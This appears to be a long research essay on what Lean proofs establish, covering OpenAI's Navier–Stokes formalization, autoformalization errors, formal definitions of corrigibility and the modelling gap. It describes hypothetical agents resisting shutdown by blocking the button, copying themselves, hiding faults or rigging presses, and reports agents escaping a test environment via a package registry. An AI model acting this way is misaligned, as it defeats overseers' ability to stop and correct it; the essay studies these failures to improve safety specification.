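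The main Lean theorem is probably faithful, because OpenAI didn't write the statement. It comes from the *Formal Conjectures* repository, and *Formal Conjectures* reports that OpenAI adapted only its imports, attributes, namespace and notation.

But the theorem contains less than the announcement. CodeKK's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, which copies the description of OpenAI's repository, paraphrases C as the claim that some smooth initial data and force allow no global smooth solution with bounded energy. The paraphrase doesn't mention a fluid at rest or a vortex. A reader who needs those details has to find them elsewhere in the repository or rely on the paper.

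The proof has no official recognition yet. Quanta Magazine published *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) on the day of the announcement, but three days later the Clay Mathematics Institute said only that the problem had "apparently been settled" (*Navier-Stokes Announcement*, 2026). TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains that the institute's rules require publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance. A decision is therefore unlikely before late 2028.

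Mathematicians also disagree about how much the result matters, because many mainly want to know whether a fluid can break down without a specially designed force. According to Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a proof in November 2026 that it can. Their claim is stronger than OpenAI's, since C and D allow the force to be zero, but it has no official recognition either.

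### A wrong argument with a correct Lean proof

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks that people call autoformalization. In the first, someone has already stated the theorem correctly in Lean, and an AI system has to turn a written proof into any Lean proof that compiles. In the second, the system has to translate every definition, lemma and argument in a text without changing its meaning. Success at the first task doesn't show that the written proof is right.

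Their simplest example is the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra this claim with a wrong proof, in which p has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, so that

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

and both factors are supposedly nonnegative. The factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 when p(0) is 1. The factor x − 1 is also negative for every x below 1. But the claim itself is true, because 1 is the double root and p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked to write the argument in Lean, GPT-6 Astra found the correct roots and returned a valid proof. A proof of this kind can be as short as this:

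```lean
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h1 : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h1]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

Someone who saw only the wrong proof and Lean's acceptance would have concluded that the wrong proof was right.

In a second example, a correct written proof shows that if A is a symmetric matrix of real numbers, the diagonal entries of A² have a nonnegative sum. The written proof first changes coordinates so that A becomes diagonal. GPT-6 Astra's Lean proof is also correct, but it skips that step and uses the symmetry of A to write the sum as a sum of squares, so Lean did not check the written argument.

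As in compiler-guided repair, nothing in the loop compares the Lean proof with the written argument. When the theorem statement is fixed, only the proof can depart from the written version. If the written proof contains a fatal error, a faithful translation of it can never compile, so the loop can succeed only by finding a different proof. This helps someone who only needs the theorem, but it removes the evidence that the written proof was wrong.

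### Two estimates in the Navier–Stokes proof

Bastounis and his colleagues found two places where OpenAI's Lean code differs from its paper. The first is Lemma 8.6, which concerns the equation Nφ = F. F is a smooth function with average zero on a torus (a square with opposite edges joined), and N takes the derivative in a fixed direction. The paper bounds φ and its first m derivatives using the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5.

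The paper's argument treats F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k made up of two whole numbers. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the wave with frequency k has size at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). Solving for φ multiplies this by at most a constant times 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^m. What remains is

(1 + |k|)^m · (1 + |k|) · (1 + |k|)^−(m+4) = (1 + |k|)^−3

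In two dimensions, the sum of these terms over all k is finite, which gives the bound. The Lean proof uses a sum with exponent −4 instead of −3, which requires one extra derivative.

The paper's estimate therefore appears to be correct if the earlier bound for solving the equation holds, but the Lean theorem doesn't establish that estimate. Bounds on a function's first four derivatives are enough to use the paper's estimate with m = 0, while the Lean theorem also requires a bound on the fifth.

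The second mismatch is in a proof that two solutions of the same problem must be identical. Let R be the size of a region of space, B a measure of how much the two velocities differ there, and A a measure of how quickly that difference varies from place to place. Both versions bound the same quantity, a flux involving pressure:

- Paper: (C/R) · [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)]
- Lean: C · [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)]

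C doesn't depend on R. The last terms agree, but the Lean bound also depends on A, and the paper's inequality relating A and B goes in the wrong direction to remove A. The Lean result is stronger in another respect, because it holds at every moment rather than almost every moment. The paper's proof cites a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof instead uses an easier fact about the same operators, which is why its bound depends on A.

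After Bastounis and his colleagues named the lemma or bound and described their concern, GPT-6 Astra reported each discrepancy in about three minutes. The prompts were leading, but the researchers then traced both differences through the public code. They also found a related pressure bound in the repository that the main theorem doesn't seem to use. A Lean lemma could therefore match the paper exactly and still not be used in the verified proof, so a reviewer would have to check what the main theorem depends on.

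The two examples show that mismatches exist, but we can infer little from them about how common or serious mismatches are in a paper of more than 120 pages. They look more like local departures from the written argument than a different overall proof. It is also unclear whether OpenAI promised a closer match. Its repository contains "formalizations of the results presented in" the paper, which could mean every lemma or only the main theorems.

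### What the critique does and does not claim

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but write that they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They object to inferring from the Lean code that the paper must be correct too, and they want the paper to go through the same peer review as any other proof.

Verifying the main theorem does not verify the paper's estimates, so readers still have to take OpenAI's word for those or check them by hand. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* calls the formalization the part that matters most, because anyone can check it without taking the company's word for the mathematics. This is right about the main theorem but not about the estimates.

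Lean verification can give some confidence in the written argument, because it rules out the possibility that the argument is for a false theorem. Bastounis and his colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they suggest that it may offer none. Imagine 100 papers, of which 60 have correct arguments, 20 have wrong arguments for true theorems, and 20 have wrong arguments for false ones. Verifying the theorems eliminates the last 20, so the share of correct arguments rises from 60% to 75%. The other 20 wrong arguments remain, and more Lean proofs of the same theorems won't expose them. If everyone already knew the theorem was true, as with the polynomial, verification adds no support of this kind.

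The critique has drawn few replies. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI said that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. This is consistent with the critique, since Lean would then have verified only one of them. Anders Hansen, who led the critique, told the newspaper that he thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem. Kevin Buzzard said in a talk at the Royal Society that AI labs were doing only one part of the job.

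Later announcements have more openly separated the theorem from its explanation. In November 2026, a committee of five physicists confirmed that another OpenAI proof, about the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics, establishes the first part of a different Millennium Problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee checked that about a million lines of Lean matched the problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

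Alpöge released his claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as around 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. He did this partly because he did not want a poor write-up attached to the problem, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Two organisations behind Lean and Mathlib checked the statement and the proof and expressed confidence in the result. Mathematicians still don't have a readable argument, but there is also no unchecked one that they could mistake for the verified proof.

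### Is resolving ambiguity harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and his colleagues also give a theoretical reason to distrust AI translations. They describe a translation problem that is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

Suppose a textbook takes a polynomial p with integer coefficients and defines N as the least natural number n for which no natural numbers x, y, … satisfy p(n, x, y, …) = 0. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if N exists. If p is x² + y² − n, then N = 3 and r = 1/4, because 0, 1 and 2 are sums of two squares and 3 is not. If p is x + y − n, then N doesn't exist, because every n has the solution x = n, y = 0.

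Lean can accept a translation of the remark even then:

```lean
noncomputable def N : ℕ := sInf {n | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n}
```

The set is empty, and Mathlib assigns the junk value 0 to the least element of an empty set of natural numbers. So r equals 1, and Lean confirms that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1. A system that retries until Lean accepts its output can therefore stop at this version, even though the textbook's N doesn't exist.

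A translator can't always decide whether N exists, even with a machine that can tell whether any program stops on a given input. Bastounis and his colleagues prove this for polynomials with at least nine unknowns besides n. A theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970 lets us build a polynomial for any program so that the equation has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. N then exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. With the machine, the translator could test n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would eventually find such an input if there is one. But if the program always stops, this search never ends, so it can't show that N doesn't exist.

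Definitions that alternate more often between "for every" and "there is" lead to still harder problems, with no highest level. The critique describes this informally by calling faithful autoformalization "harder than any computational problem". This description applies to a translator that must handle every such definition and always give either a faithful translation or a correct refusal.

The result implies much less for someone checking one statement. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular N exists, just as the undecidability of the halting problem doesn't prevent programmers from proving that a particular program stops. For x² + y² − n, the proof is one line long. A translator can also answer "I don't know", or add the existence of N as an explicit hypothesis and let the author prove it. Human translators face the same limit, unless human reasoning can do something that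 no program can.

It's also debatable whether the example is about ambiguity. The textbook's definition has a clear meaning, but we don't know whether anything satisfies it. Most of the misformalizations described earlier, such as a dropped hypothesis or two swapped quantifiers, have nothing to do with undecidable problems. The theorem does rule out a perfect automatic checker for arbitrary mathematical text. A deceptive AI system could look for cases that a checker can't settle, so a cautious user should reject any definition whose object hasn't been proved to exist, rather than wait for a disproof.

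### When an AI explains its own theorem

When an AI system delivers a verified theorem with a prose explanation, the proof supports the theorem but not the explanation. The explanation often matters more for what people do next, because they use it to decide whether the result still applies after a change.

Suppose an AI system proves that a certain agent never disables its off switch, and says this is because the agent is indifferent between being on and off. The Lean proof might never use indifference, because the formal model gives the agent no action that could disable the switch. The theorem is true and the proof is valid, but an engineer who believed the explanation might give the next version of the agent more actions and expect indifference to keep it safe.

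Back-translation of the Lean proof at least starts from the argument that Lean checked, but it doesn't fully solve this because, as Bastounis and his colleagues point out, someone must then check the translation too. A stronger precaution is to write the important steps of the explanation as Lean statements before the proof exists, then check that each one has a proof and that the main theorem's proof uses it. In the off-switch example, the earlier test for unnecessary hypotheses would be enough. If the proof still compiled without the assumption of indifference, the explanation would be wrong about why the theorem holds.

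## Why are alignment claims harder to state formally than mathematical ones?

In the off-switch example, the theorem was true and only its explanation was wrong. But a good theorem about an off switch is difficult to write, even for someone who knows Lean well and has no wish to mislead anyone. Anyone who formalizes "the agent does not resist shutdown" first has to decide what counts as an agent, as shutting down and as resisting. "Every prime greater than 2 is odd" sounds about as simple but doesn't require such decisions, because Mathlib defines "prime" and "odd" and mathematicians agree on both definitions.

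### Version 1: a press always leads to shutdown

Imagine an agent with a shutdown button and two possible actions. If it leaves the button alone, its supervisors press it with probability 0.5. If it blocks the button, they can't press it. The agent gets a reward of 10 if it keeps running and 0 if it shuts down. A natural first attempt at the formal claim is that whenever someone presses the button, the agent shuts down:

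```lean
∀ r ∈ runs agent, Pressed r → ShutsDown r
```

Here `runs agent` stands for every sequence of events that can follow from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent always obeys the button and otherwise maximises its expected reward. Leaving the button alone gives an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, while blocking it gives 10, so the agent blocks it. No run then contains a press, so version 1 is vacuously true. It would still be true if the agent were built to ignore the button.

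A vacuity test catches this only if it checks whether a press occurs in some run of this particular agent. Checking whether the model allows presses is not enough, because the button would sometimes be pressed with an agent that left it alone.

### Version 2: the probability of a press stays the same

Version 2 also requires the agent's action to leave the probability of a press at 0.5, which is what it would be if the agent left the button alone. Blocking reduces the probability to 0, so version 2 excludes it.

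Suppose the agent can also take a third action, copying itself to another computer without touching the button. The supervisors still press the button half the time, and the original still shuts down when they do. If the copy earns the same reward for running, copying earns 10 and leaving the button alone earns 5. An agent that copies itself therefore satisfies version 2, though most people would say it resisted shutdown. A formalizer could forbid copies, but the agent might then write a different program with the same goal, or pay someone to restart it.

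Version 2 also places no condition on when the presses happen. Suppose the supervisors press the button whenever they see a certain fault, which occurs half the time. An agent could hide the fault and send false alarms at random half the time. The probability of a press would still be 0.5, but the button would no longer reliably stop the agent when something was wrong.

Version 2 also forbids some good behaviour. A cleaning robot that mops up a leak before anyone slips makes its supervisors less likely to press the button, and so violates the condition. Therefore, neither version 2 nor the intended claim implies the other.

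### Version 3: the agent is indifferent to the button

Version 3 makes indifference a hypothesis. If the agent expects the same utility v whether or not someone presses the button, then an action that leads to a press with probability p is worth

p·v + (1 − p)·v = v

The result doesn't depend on p, so the agent gains nothing by changing p. The proof is one line of algebra because the hypothesis contains most of the conclusion, and the hard part is building an agent that satisfies the hypothesis.

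In the example, someone could do this by giving the agent a reward of 10 for shutting down, the same as for running. This removes the incentive to block the button, but the agent may still block it, since it has no reason not to. "Has no incentive to resist" and "does not resist" are different claims, and the English sentence could loosely express either.

The reward for shutting down also has to be exactly right. If it is 8, leaving the button alone is worth 9, which is less than the 10 for blocking it. If it is 12, leaving the button alone is worth 11, but guaranteeing a press is worth 12. An agent that couldn't press the button itself might then misbehave until its supervisors pressed it.

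Version 3 passes the earlier tests for vacuous statements and unnecessary hypotheses, so a person still has to notice how much its hypothesis assumes.

### Building indifference into the agent

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tried to construct an indifferent agent instead of assuming one. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. Their agent has a normal utility function, U_N, and a second one, U_S, that rewards shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets U_N. If somebody does, it gets U_S plus a correction that depends on its earlier action a:

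f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

E is the expected value. The correction makes the agent expect the same utility with or without a press, and it adjusts if running becomes more or less valuable. Since f(a) is already fixed when the press happens, it doesn't affect what the agent does afterwards, so the agent still shuts down.

Soares and his colleagues show that this agent will not accept even the smallest loss just to change the probability that the button is pressed. But they also describe a case in which it interferes with the button. The agent will get 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. It could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. The agent values each action as if the button will stay unpressed, and with the arm in place, an unpressed button means that the coin landed heads. So it values building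 the arm at 10 and builds it.

The apparent contradiction with version 3 comes from two meanings of "indifferent". The one-line proof requires a single value v for all actions. The construction guarantees only that, for each action, the agent expects the same value with or without a press, and that value can differ between actions. This is the same quantifier swap as in version C of the extreme value theorem. Version 3 is false under the weaker hypothesis, as the coin shows, and true under the stronger one, which holds only for an agent that values all its actions equally, including doing its job and doing nothing.

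The construction doesn't deal with copies either. In another of the paper's examples, the agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site, but it will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button.

### What changes in a paraphrase

Soares and colleagues list five criteria for the utility function of an agent with a shutdown button. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, paraphrases the criteria before proving theorems about an agent designed to meet them. The two lists look almost the same:

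| | Original: the utility function | Paraphrase: the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | must reward shutting down after a press | willingly shuts down after a press |
| 2 | must give no incentive to prevent a press | must not stop people from pressing the button |
| 3 | must give no incentive to cause a press | must not seek to cause a press |
| 4 | must encourage building other agents only insofar as they obey shutdown commands | must build only agents that obey shutdown commands |
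| 5 | should otherwise lead the agent to maximise U_N, the programmers' untrusted first attempt at stating their goals | otherwise maximises U_N, the "intended utility function" |

The paraphrase of the first criterion describes behaviour instead of an incentive. This makes little difference for an agent that maximises its utility perfectly, but a trained system may not do what its utility function rewards.

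The change matters more in the second. An agent that would block the button if it could, but is locked out of the room, satisfies the paraphrase but violates the original. Soares and his colleagues warn against building such an agent because it might find a way around the lock. The paraphrase is titled "No shutdown-prevention incentives", so Nayebi probably intended the original meaning, but a translator who formalized only the sentence under the title would lose that meaning.

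The third criterion hardly changes, because "seek" preserves the idea of an incentive. For the fourth, neither version implies the other. An agent that accidentally builds a disobedient successor violates the paraphrase but not necessarily the original. An agent that has an incentive to build disobedient successors but lacks the skill violates the original but not necessarily the paraphrase.

The fifth changes the role of U_N. In the original, the programmers' real goal is a different function, U*, and the main reason to have a button is that U_N may be wrong. If U_N were the intended function, obeying the button would matter less.

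### From the paraphrase to the theorems

The claim changes further between the paraphrase and the mathematics. In the simplest setting, the agent can act at once and disable the off switch, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. Its utility is a weighted sum of five parts: waiting for approval, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects, and doing the task. The weights keep the task from outweighing the rest.

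The first criterion, shutting down after a press, becomes the claim that the agent always waits for approval. The part with the largest weight gives +1 for waiting and −1 for either alternative, so the theorem largely shows that an agent rewarded above all for waiting will wait. As in version 3, the design assumes much of the conclusion. The paper also has further results, such as a bound on the chance of failure when a system learns the five parts imperfectly.

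In the setting with several rounds, the same criterion requires the agent to shut down if either party chooses "off". The rules of the game guarantee this whatever the agent does, so even an agent that never waits, and therefore never lets a person choose "off", meets the criterion. This is the weakness of version 1, and the paper needs a separate condition against disabling or hiding the switch.

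For the second criterion, the theorem is that the agent never changes whether the switch works. In the 2025 text, this is true by definition. The paper defines the shutdown states as all the states that can result when the agent switches itself off or when it waits and a person chooses "off". It then defines the switch as functional if waiting, followed by a person choosing "off", leads to a shutdown state. It always does, even if the switch is broken and the agent keeps running. In Lean, the proof takes one line:

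```lean
variable {State : Type} (offByAgent offByHuman : State → State)

def shutdownStates : Set State :=
  {t | ∃ s, t = offByAgent s ∨ t = offByHuman s}

theorem always_functional (s : State) :
    offByHuman s ∈ shutdownStates offByAgent offByHuman :=
  ⟨s, Or.inr rfl⟩
```

Nayebi's February 2026 version fixes this. Each state now records whether the agent is on or off, and a shutdown state is one in which it is off. The claim then has real content, but it may need another assumption. The agent waits for approval whatever it proposes, so a person could approve an action that happens to damage the switch. The stated definitions don't seem to rule this out.

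Both versions also penalise any change in whether the switch works, so the agent receives the same penalty for repairing a broken switch as for breaking a working one. But the 2015 paper's broader description of corrigibility includes repairing broken safety measures, or at least reporting that they are broken.

These are errors and choices by specialists working in ordinary mathematical prose, with no AI translator involved.

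### What mathematicians can usually rely on

A formalizer working on a textbook theorem can usually look up the definition of each term, but "shut down" has no such definition. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent constructing a building should do if someone presses its shutdown button. If it drops control of the machinery immediately, it could endanger people nearby. If it first takes apart what it has built, part of the agent must keep running for hours or days. A strict definition of shutdown would require the agent to drop control immediately, while one that allows time for a safe stop might also allow an agent to keep running on the pretext of tidying up.

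Researchers don't agree on the larger concepts either, so a theorem that an agent is "safe to shut down" could mean several different things. Arbital's *Utility indifference* uses three criteria for a closely related problem: the agent must want to preserve the button and what it does, must not try to prevent a press, and must not try to cause one. Another definition, which Nayebi attributes to Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, includes a requirement that the human supervisor switch the agent off whenever letting it act looks worse than shutting it down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI system the goal of being shut down. Such a system wouldn't resist shutdown, but it would conflict with the third criterion in the 2015 list.

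Mathematicians also share the work of checking definitions. Kang and Kim point out that mathematicians treat the adequacy of their definitions as common background and don't re-examine it for every theorem. Thousands of proofs use Mathlib's definition of a compact set, and an error in it would probably have caused problems in some of them. People have begun to prove alignment results in Lean, but there doesn't seem to be a comparable, widely reviewed library for agents, shutdown or corrigibility. Each author therefore tends to write definitions that nobody else has used.

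Sanity lemmas can help check a new definition, but the most informative ones need known examples. For example, a definition of "prime" should include 7 and exclude 9. For corrigibility, it is easy to list agents that should fail, such as one that blocks the button, one that copies itself and one that builds the arm in the coin example. Useful agents that should pass are much harder to find. The 2015 paper reports no design that meets all five criteria, and Nayebi's agent meets them only in the paper's own formal version. An agent that does nothing is a poor test case because almost any definition would accept it.

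Without good positive examples, a formalizer may not notice that nothing can satisfy a definition, as with the faulty one for polynomials with odd coefficients. This could happen with corrigibility, because Soares and his colleagues see a tension between their fourth and fifth criteria. An agent that simply maximises U_N until someone presses the button won't use any resources to keep its successors obedient. If a formal version made the two criteria contradictory, every theorem about "all corrigible agents" would be vacuous.

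The source may not settle such questions. When Green's problem omitted "for sufficiently large N", experts knew what to add. Soares and his colleagues, by contrast, write that they aren't yet sure what corrigible behaviour involves, and they ask how much effort an agent should put into preserving its shutdown behaviour. Unlimited effort is a bad answer, because the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. A formalizer has to choose some answer, even though the authors hadn't decided on one.

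Small errors in definitions can also do more damage in alignment than in mathematics, because an agent may look for them. Suppose a designer subtracts a penalty from an agent's utility whenever its behavior meets a formal definition of deception. If deceiving people would still help the agent, the penalty gives it a reason to search for ways of misleading them that the definition doesn't cover.

### Faithful statements about the wrong system

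Even a perfect formalization of a claim can fail to protect anyone if the mathematical model differs from the real system. This problem, called the modelling gap, is separate from misformalization.

Suppose engineers claim that their agent can't lower the chance of a press, and they intend this to cover any copies it makes. If the formal definition of the agent leaves out copies, the statement is a misformalization, and comparing it with the claim can reveal the error. If the claim is instead only about an agent with the two original actions, and the formal statement expresses this correctly, the statement is faithful. But the theorem doesn't apply to a deployed agent that also has internet access and can copy itself. Reading the Lean file can't reveal this mismatch, so someone has to compare the model with the deployed system.

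Kang and Kim describe a case from July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents got out through a package registry, a service for downloading software. In the model that guided the safety tests, the registry only supplied packages, but the deployed registry could also be made to send requests to other computers. Kang and Kim argue that a proof of safety for that model would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

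A proof about a formal model carries over to the deployed system when the system can do nothing that the model leaves out. The model may therefore give the agent more options than it really has, which makes the theorem harder to prove but still useful. If the model omits even one of the agent's real options, the theorem can be worthless.

The model can also be wrong about what the agent believes. A system that is uncertain about its goals may have a reason to accept shutdown, because a press of the shutdown button gives it information about which actions are valuable. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that programming errors in such a system's reward function can remove this incentive.

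Suppose, as a made-up example, that an agent thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and that a supervisor will press the shutdown button if the plan is bad. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, while waiting for the supervisor is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent waits. If a programmer leaves out the possibility that the plan is bad, the agent is certain that the plan is worth 10. If it also expects the supervisor to press the button by mistake 10% of the time, waiting is worth only 9, so it acts at once. A theorem about the first agent can be true and faithful without applying to the second.

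Most of the corrigibility theorems concern agents that choose whatever maximises a known utility function, and current language models don't obviously work that way. Nayebi acknowledges that the results are not a ready-made solution for today's language models.

### Which safety properties can people specify?

Researchers disagree about how much of AI safety can be specified formally. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* aims for strong quantitative guarantees, including for highly autonomous systems with general intelligence. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one approach among several but argues that many papers claim too much for it.

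One of the paper's authors replied to such criticism in the post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, but some readers were unconvinced. One comment on the post asks how anyone would specify that an AI system doesn't exploit human psychology. Another calls it "risible" to expect that people will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties.

The obvious answers to the question about psychology are either too strong or too weak. A rule that the AI system must not change what people decide would be too strong, as version 2 was for the cleaning robot, because good advice changes decisions too. A rule against false statements would be too weak, because a system can mislead people with a careful selection of true ones.

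Ordinary software is often poorly specified as well. *Specifications Don't Exist*, by Galois, a company that verifies software for clients, describes how tests, code comments, regulations, customers' preferences and the team's unwritten knowledge usually take the place of a specification. These are all incomplete, and no two of them match. If people can't agree on what a web browser should do, they are unlikely to agree on a formal definition of good behaviour for a general-purpose AI system.

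Some formal-methods researchers who work on AI security accept this and don't try to specify alignment at all. They think a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. They would rather verify the ordinary software around an AI system, such as encryption, remote-login tools and the interface through which the AI submits code. They treat this as one layer of defence among several, since an attacker may still exploit something the specification leaves out. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* who shares many of the critics' doubts also thinks AI systems could do real good by making software more secure.

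A comment on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes a more ambitious version of this reply. It suggests that AI could transform the economy without people talking directly to a very powerful system, if they agreed on specifications and safeguards for particular narrow uses. This seems right for some tasks. Here is a complete specification for a program that sorts lists of natural numbers:

```lean
∀ l : List ℕ, (sort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort l).Perm l
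```

The first half of the sorting specification requires the output to be in increasing order, and the second requires it to contain the same numbers as the input. Both use standard definitions, and anyone can test them on [3, 1, 2]. Each list has only one correct output, so an AI system that wrote the program couldn't hide a message in the output.

Most useful tasks leave more freedom. Many engine designs could meet the same specification, and the comment warns that a malicious system could encode harmful messages in details the specification doesn't cover.

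A narrower claim about shutdown might be that a controller cuts the power to certain computers within two seconds of a signal on a certain wire, whatever software they are running. Engineers can define each of these terms and test them on the real equipment. The claim covers every possible agent on those computers, so nobody has to define incentives or resistance. It does not cover a copy of the agent running somewhere else, or an agent that persuades its supervisors never to send the signal.

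## What do existing formal proofs of alignment results establish?

A few results about AI alignment and oversight have machine-checked proofs. They are theorems about probability, computation, preferences and legal rules, and none of them shows that a real AI system is safe. Their formal statements vary a lot in quality. Two people independently formalized one of the results, and their versions agreed. Another includes a definition of "aligned" that only an AI system with no preferences can meet.

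### Natural latents

John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions asks when different minds, such as a person and an AI system, will arrive at the same concepts. A natural latent is a mathematical version of a shared concept. Suppose two cameras photograph the same tossed coin, each with its own random blur, and call the photographs X and Y. The result of the toss is a natural latent because it meets two conditions:

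- **Mediation:** for someone who knows the result, X carries no further information about Y.
- **Redundancy:** either photograph alone is enough to work out the result.

If the latent combines the result with a random number that neither camera recorded, strict redundancy fails because neither photograph determines the number. A looser version still holds, because someone who has seen one photograph learns nothing more about the latent from the other. A latent that meets the looser condition is called a stochastic natural latent, and one that meets the strict condition is called deterministic. In this example, it is easy to turn the stochastic latent into a deterministic one by dropping the random number.

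The theorem is that something like this always works, even when the conditions hold only approximately. Write I for mutual information (how many bits one variable reveals about another) and H for entropy (how many bits remain unknown). Then there is a constant C such that, for any X and Y with finitely many values, some function Γ of X and Y satisfies

I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C · [I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X)]

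for every latent Λ. The left side adds up the errors of the deterministic latent, and the bracket adds up those of the stochastic one.

Wentworth and David Lorell thought they had proved a version of this with a constant of 9, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step. In 2026, Lorell spent about a month getting AI systems to formalize and prove the result in Lean, and they succeeded with a constant of 1771. Lorell judged the formal statement to be correct, but he had not studied the proof closely and didn't publish a version in prose because it was too ugly.

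Lean was clearly useful here. Another researcher had spent about two weeks prompting Claude Fable to prove the same thing, and Fable claimed a similar result. When the researcher insisted on a formal proof, Fable spent another week on dozens of rounds of finding and fixing flaws, but never finished. The researcher gave up, unable to tell how much of the argument was valid.

The evidence that Lorell's statement is faithful is also unusually good. Someone else had formalized the conjecture by hand before Lorell announced his proof. That person connected Lorell's proof to the handwritten statement with a small amount of extra code and ran Comparator on the result. This is close to the check the Manifund proposal recommends, and an AI-written statement that was much too weak would probably have failed it. The two formalizers could still have misread the conjecture in the same way, but that seems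 unlikely for a statement built from standard quantities.

A constant of 1771 isn't much use in practice. If X and Y are single bits, a Γ that ignores both has a total error of at most 1 bit, so the theorem adds nothing for single bits unless the stochastic errors total less than 1/1771 of a bit. Contributors lowered the constant to 698, 517, 96 and then below 7, with Lean proofs. When the figure was 698, a review by Claude Opus 5 noted that the smaller constant was in a separate theorem and that the main theorems still had 1771, so someone who ran every check on the main theorems would have verified a weaker result than the headline one.

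Lorell had also estimated from experiments that the true constant was about 1.838. This estimate was not part of the Lean proof, and it was wrong. A later computer proof, done outside Lean, puts the constant above 2.

### Two things the theorem could be mistaken for

In ordinary language, the theorem is that if an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, so does an approximate deterministic one. A reader could take this to mean that the deterministic latent Γ does about as well as the stochastic latent Λ on mediation and on redundancy separately. One contributor wanted to prove a result like that, in which Γ's mediation error is no larger than Λ's and its redundancy error is at most a constant multiple of Λ's, but Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample.

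Let X be a fair coin toss and Y a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. Let Λ reveal X with probability 1% and otherwise be blank. This barely helps with mediation, reducing the error from 0.531 bits to 0.526, and the redundancy error is only 0.0047 bits. A deterministic Γ can't be blank at random 99% of the time. If it ignores both X and Y, its mediation error stays at 0.531 bits, above Λ's 0.526. If it uses either, its redundancy error is at least 0.469 bits, 100 times that of Λ. This ratio grows without limit as the probability that Λ reveals X approaches zero. Lorell's theorem still holds because it compares total errors, and the Γ that ignores both variables has a total error of 0.531 bits, against 0.530 for Λ.

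The other mix-up happened when a contributor used GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem to any number of observations. He read the formal statement and definitions and was happy with them. Then someone asked which errors the theorem added up, and while answering he noticed that it covered weak natural latents, when he had meant strong ones. A latent is strong if each observation alone determines it, and weak if the remaining observations determine it whenever any one is left out.

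The weak and strong conditions are the same with two observations, but can be very different with three. For example, if the observations are two random bits and a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ, and the latent is all three bits, then any two observations determine the latent but no single one does. The latent is therefore weak but not strong. The contributor's theorem gave only a weak deterministic latent from a strong stochastic one. He later extended the proof to cover both kinds. The review missed his mistake even though the reviewer knew the subject, had chosen the theorem himself and had looked specifically at the statement.

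None of this shows that neural networks represent natural latents or that human concepts are natural latents, which are both empirical questions. One contributor who used a lot of computing power on the problem doesn't think the theorem is particularly important for Wentworth's wider research.

### A debate with an idealised human judge

Debate is a proposal for scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judges. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes protocols in which the human needs to check only one step of a long argument. Geoffrey Irving wrote both the formal statement and the formal proof of the main theorem, and Eric Wieser reviewed the code.

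The argument is modelled as a long computation. At each step, the next bit is 1 with some probability that depends on human judgement. The players in the Lean code are Alice, Bob and a verifier called Vera:

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1.
2. If Bob accepts her figure, the protocol draws the bit with that probability and the debate moves on.
3. If Bob objects, Vera samples human judgements to check that one figure, and her verdict ends the debate.
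4. If Bob never objects, the final bit is the answer.

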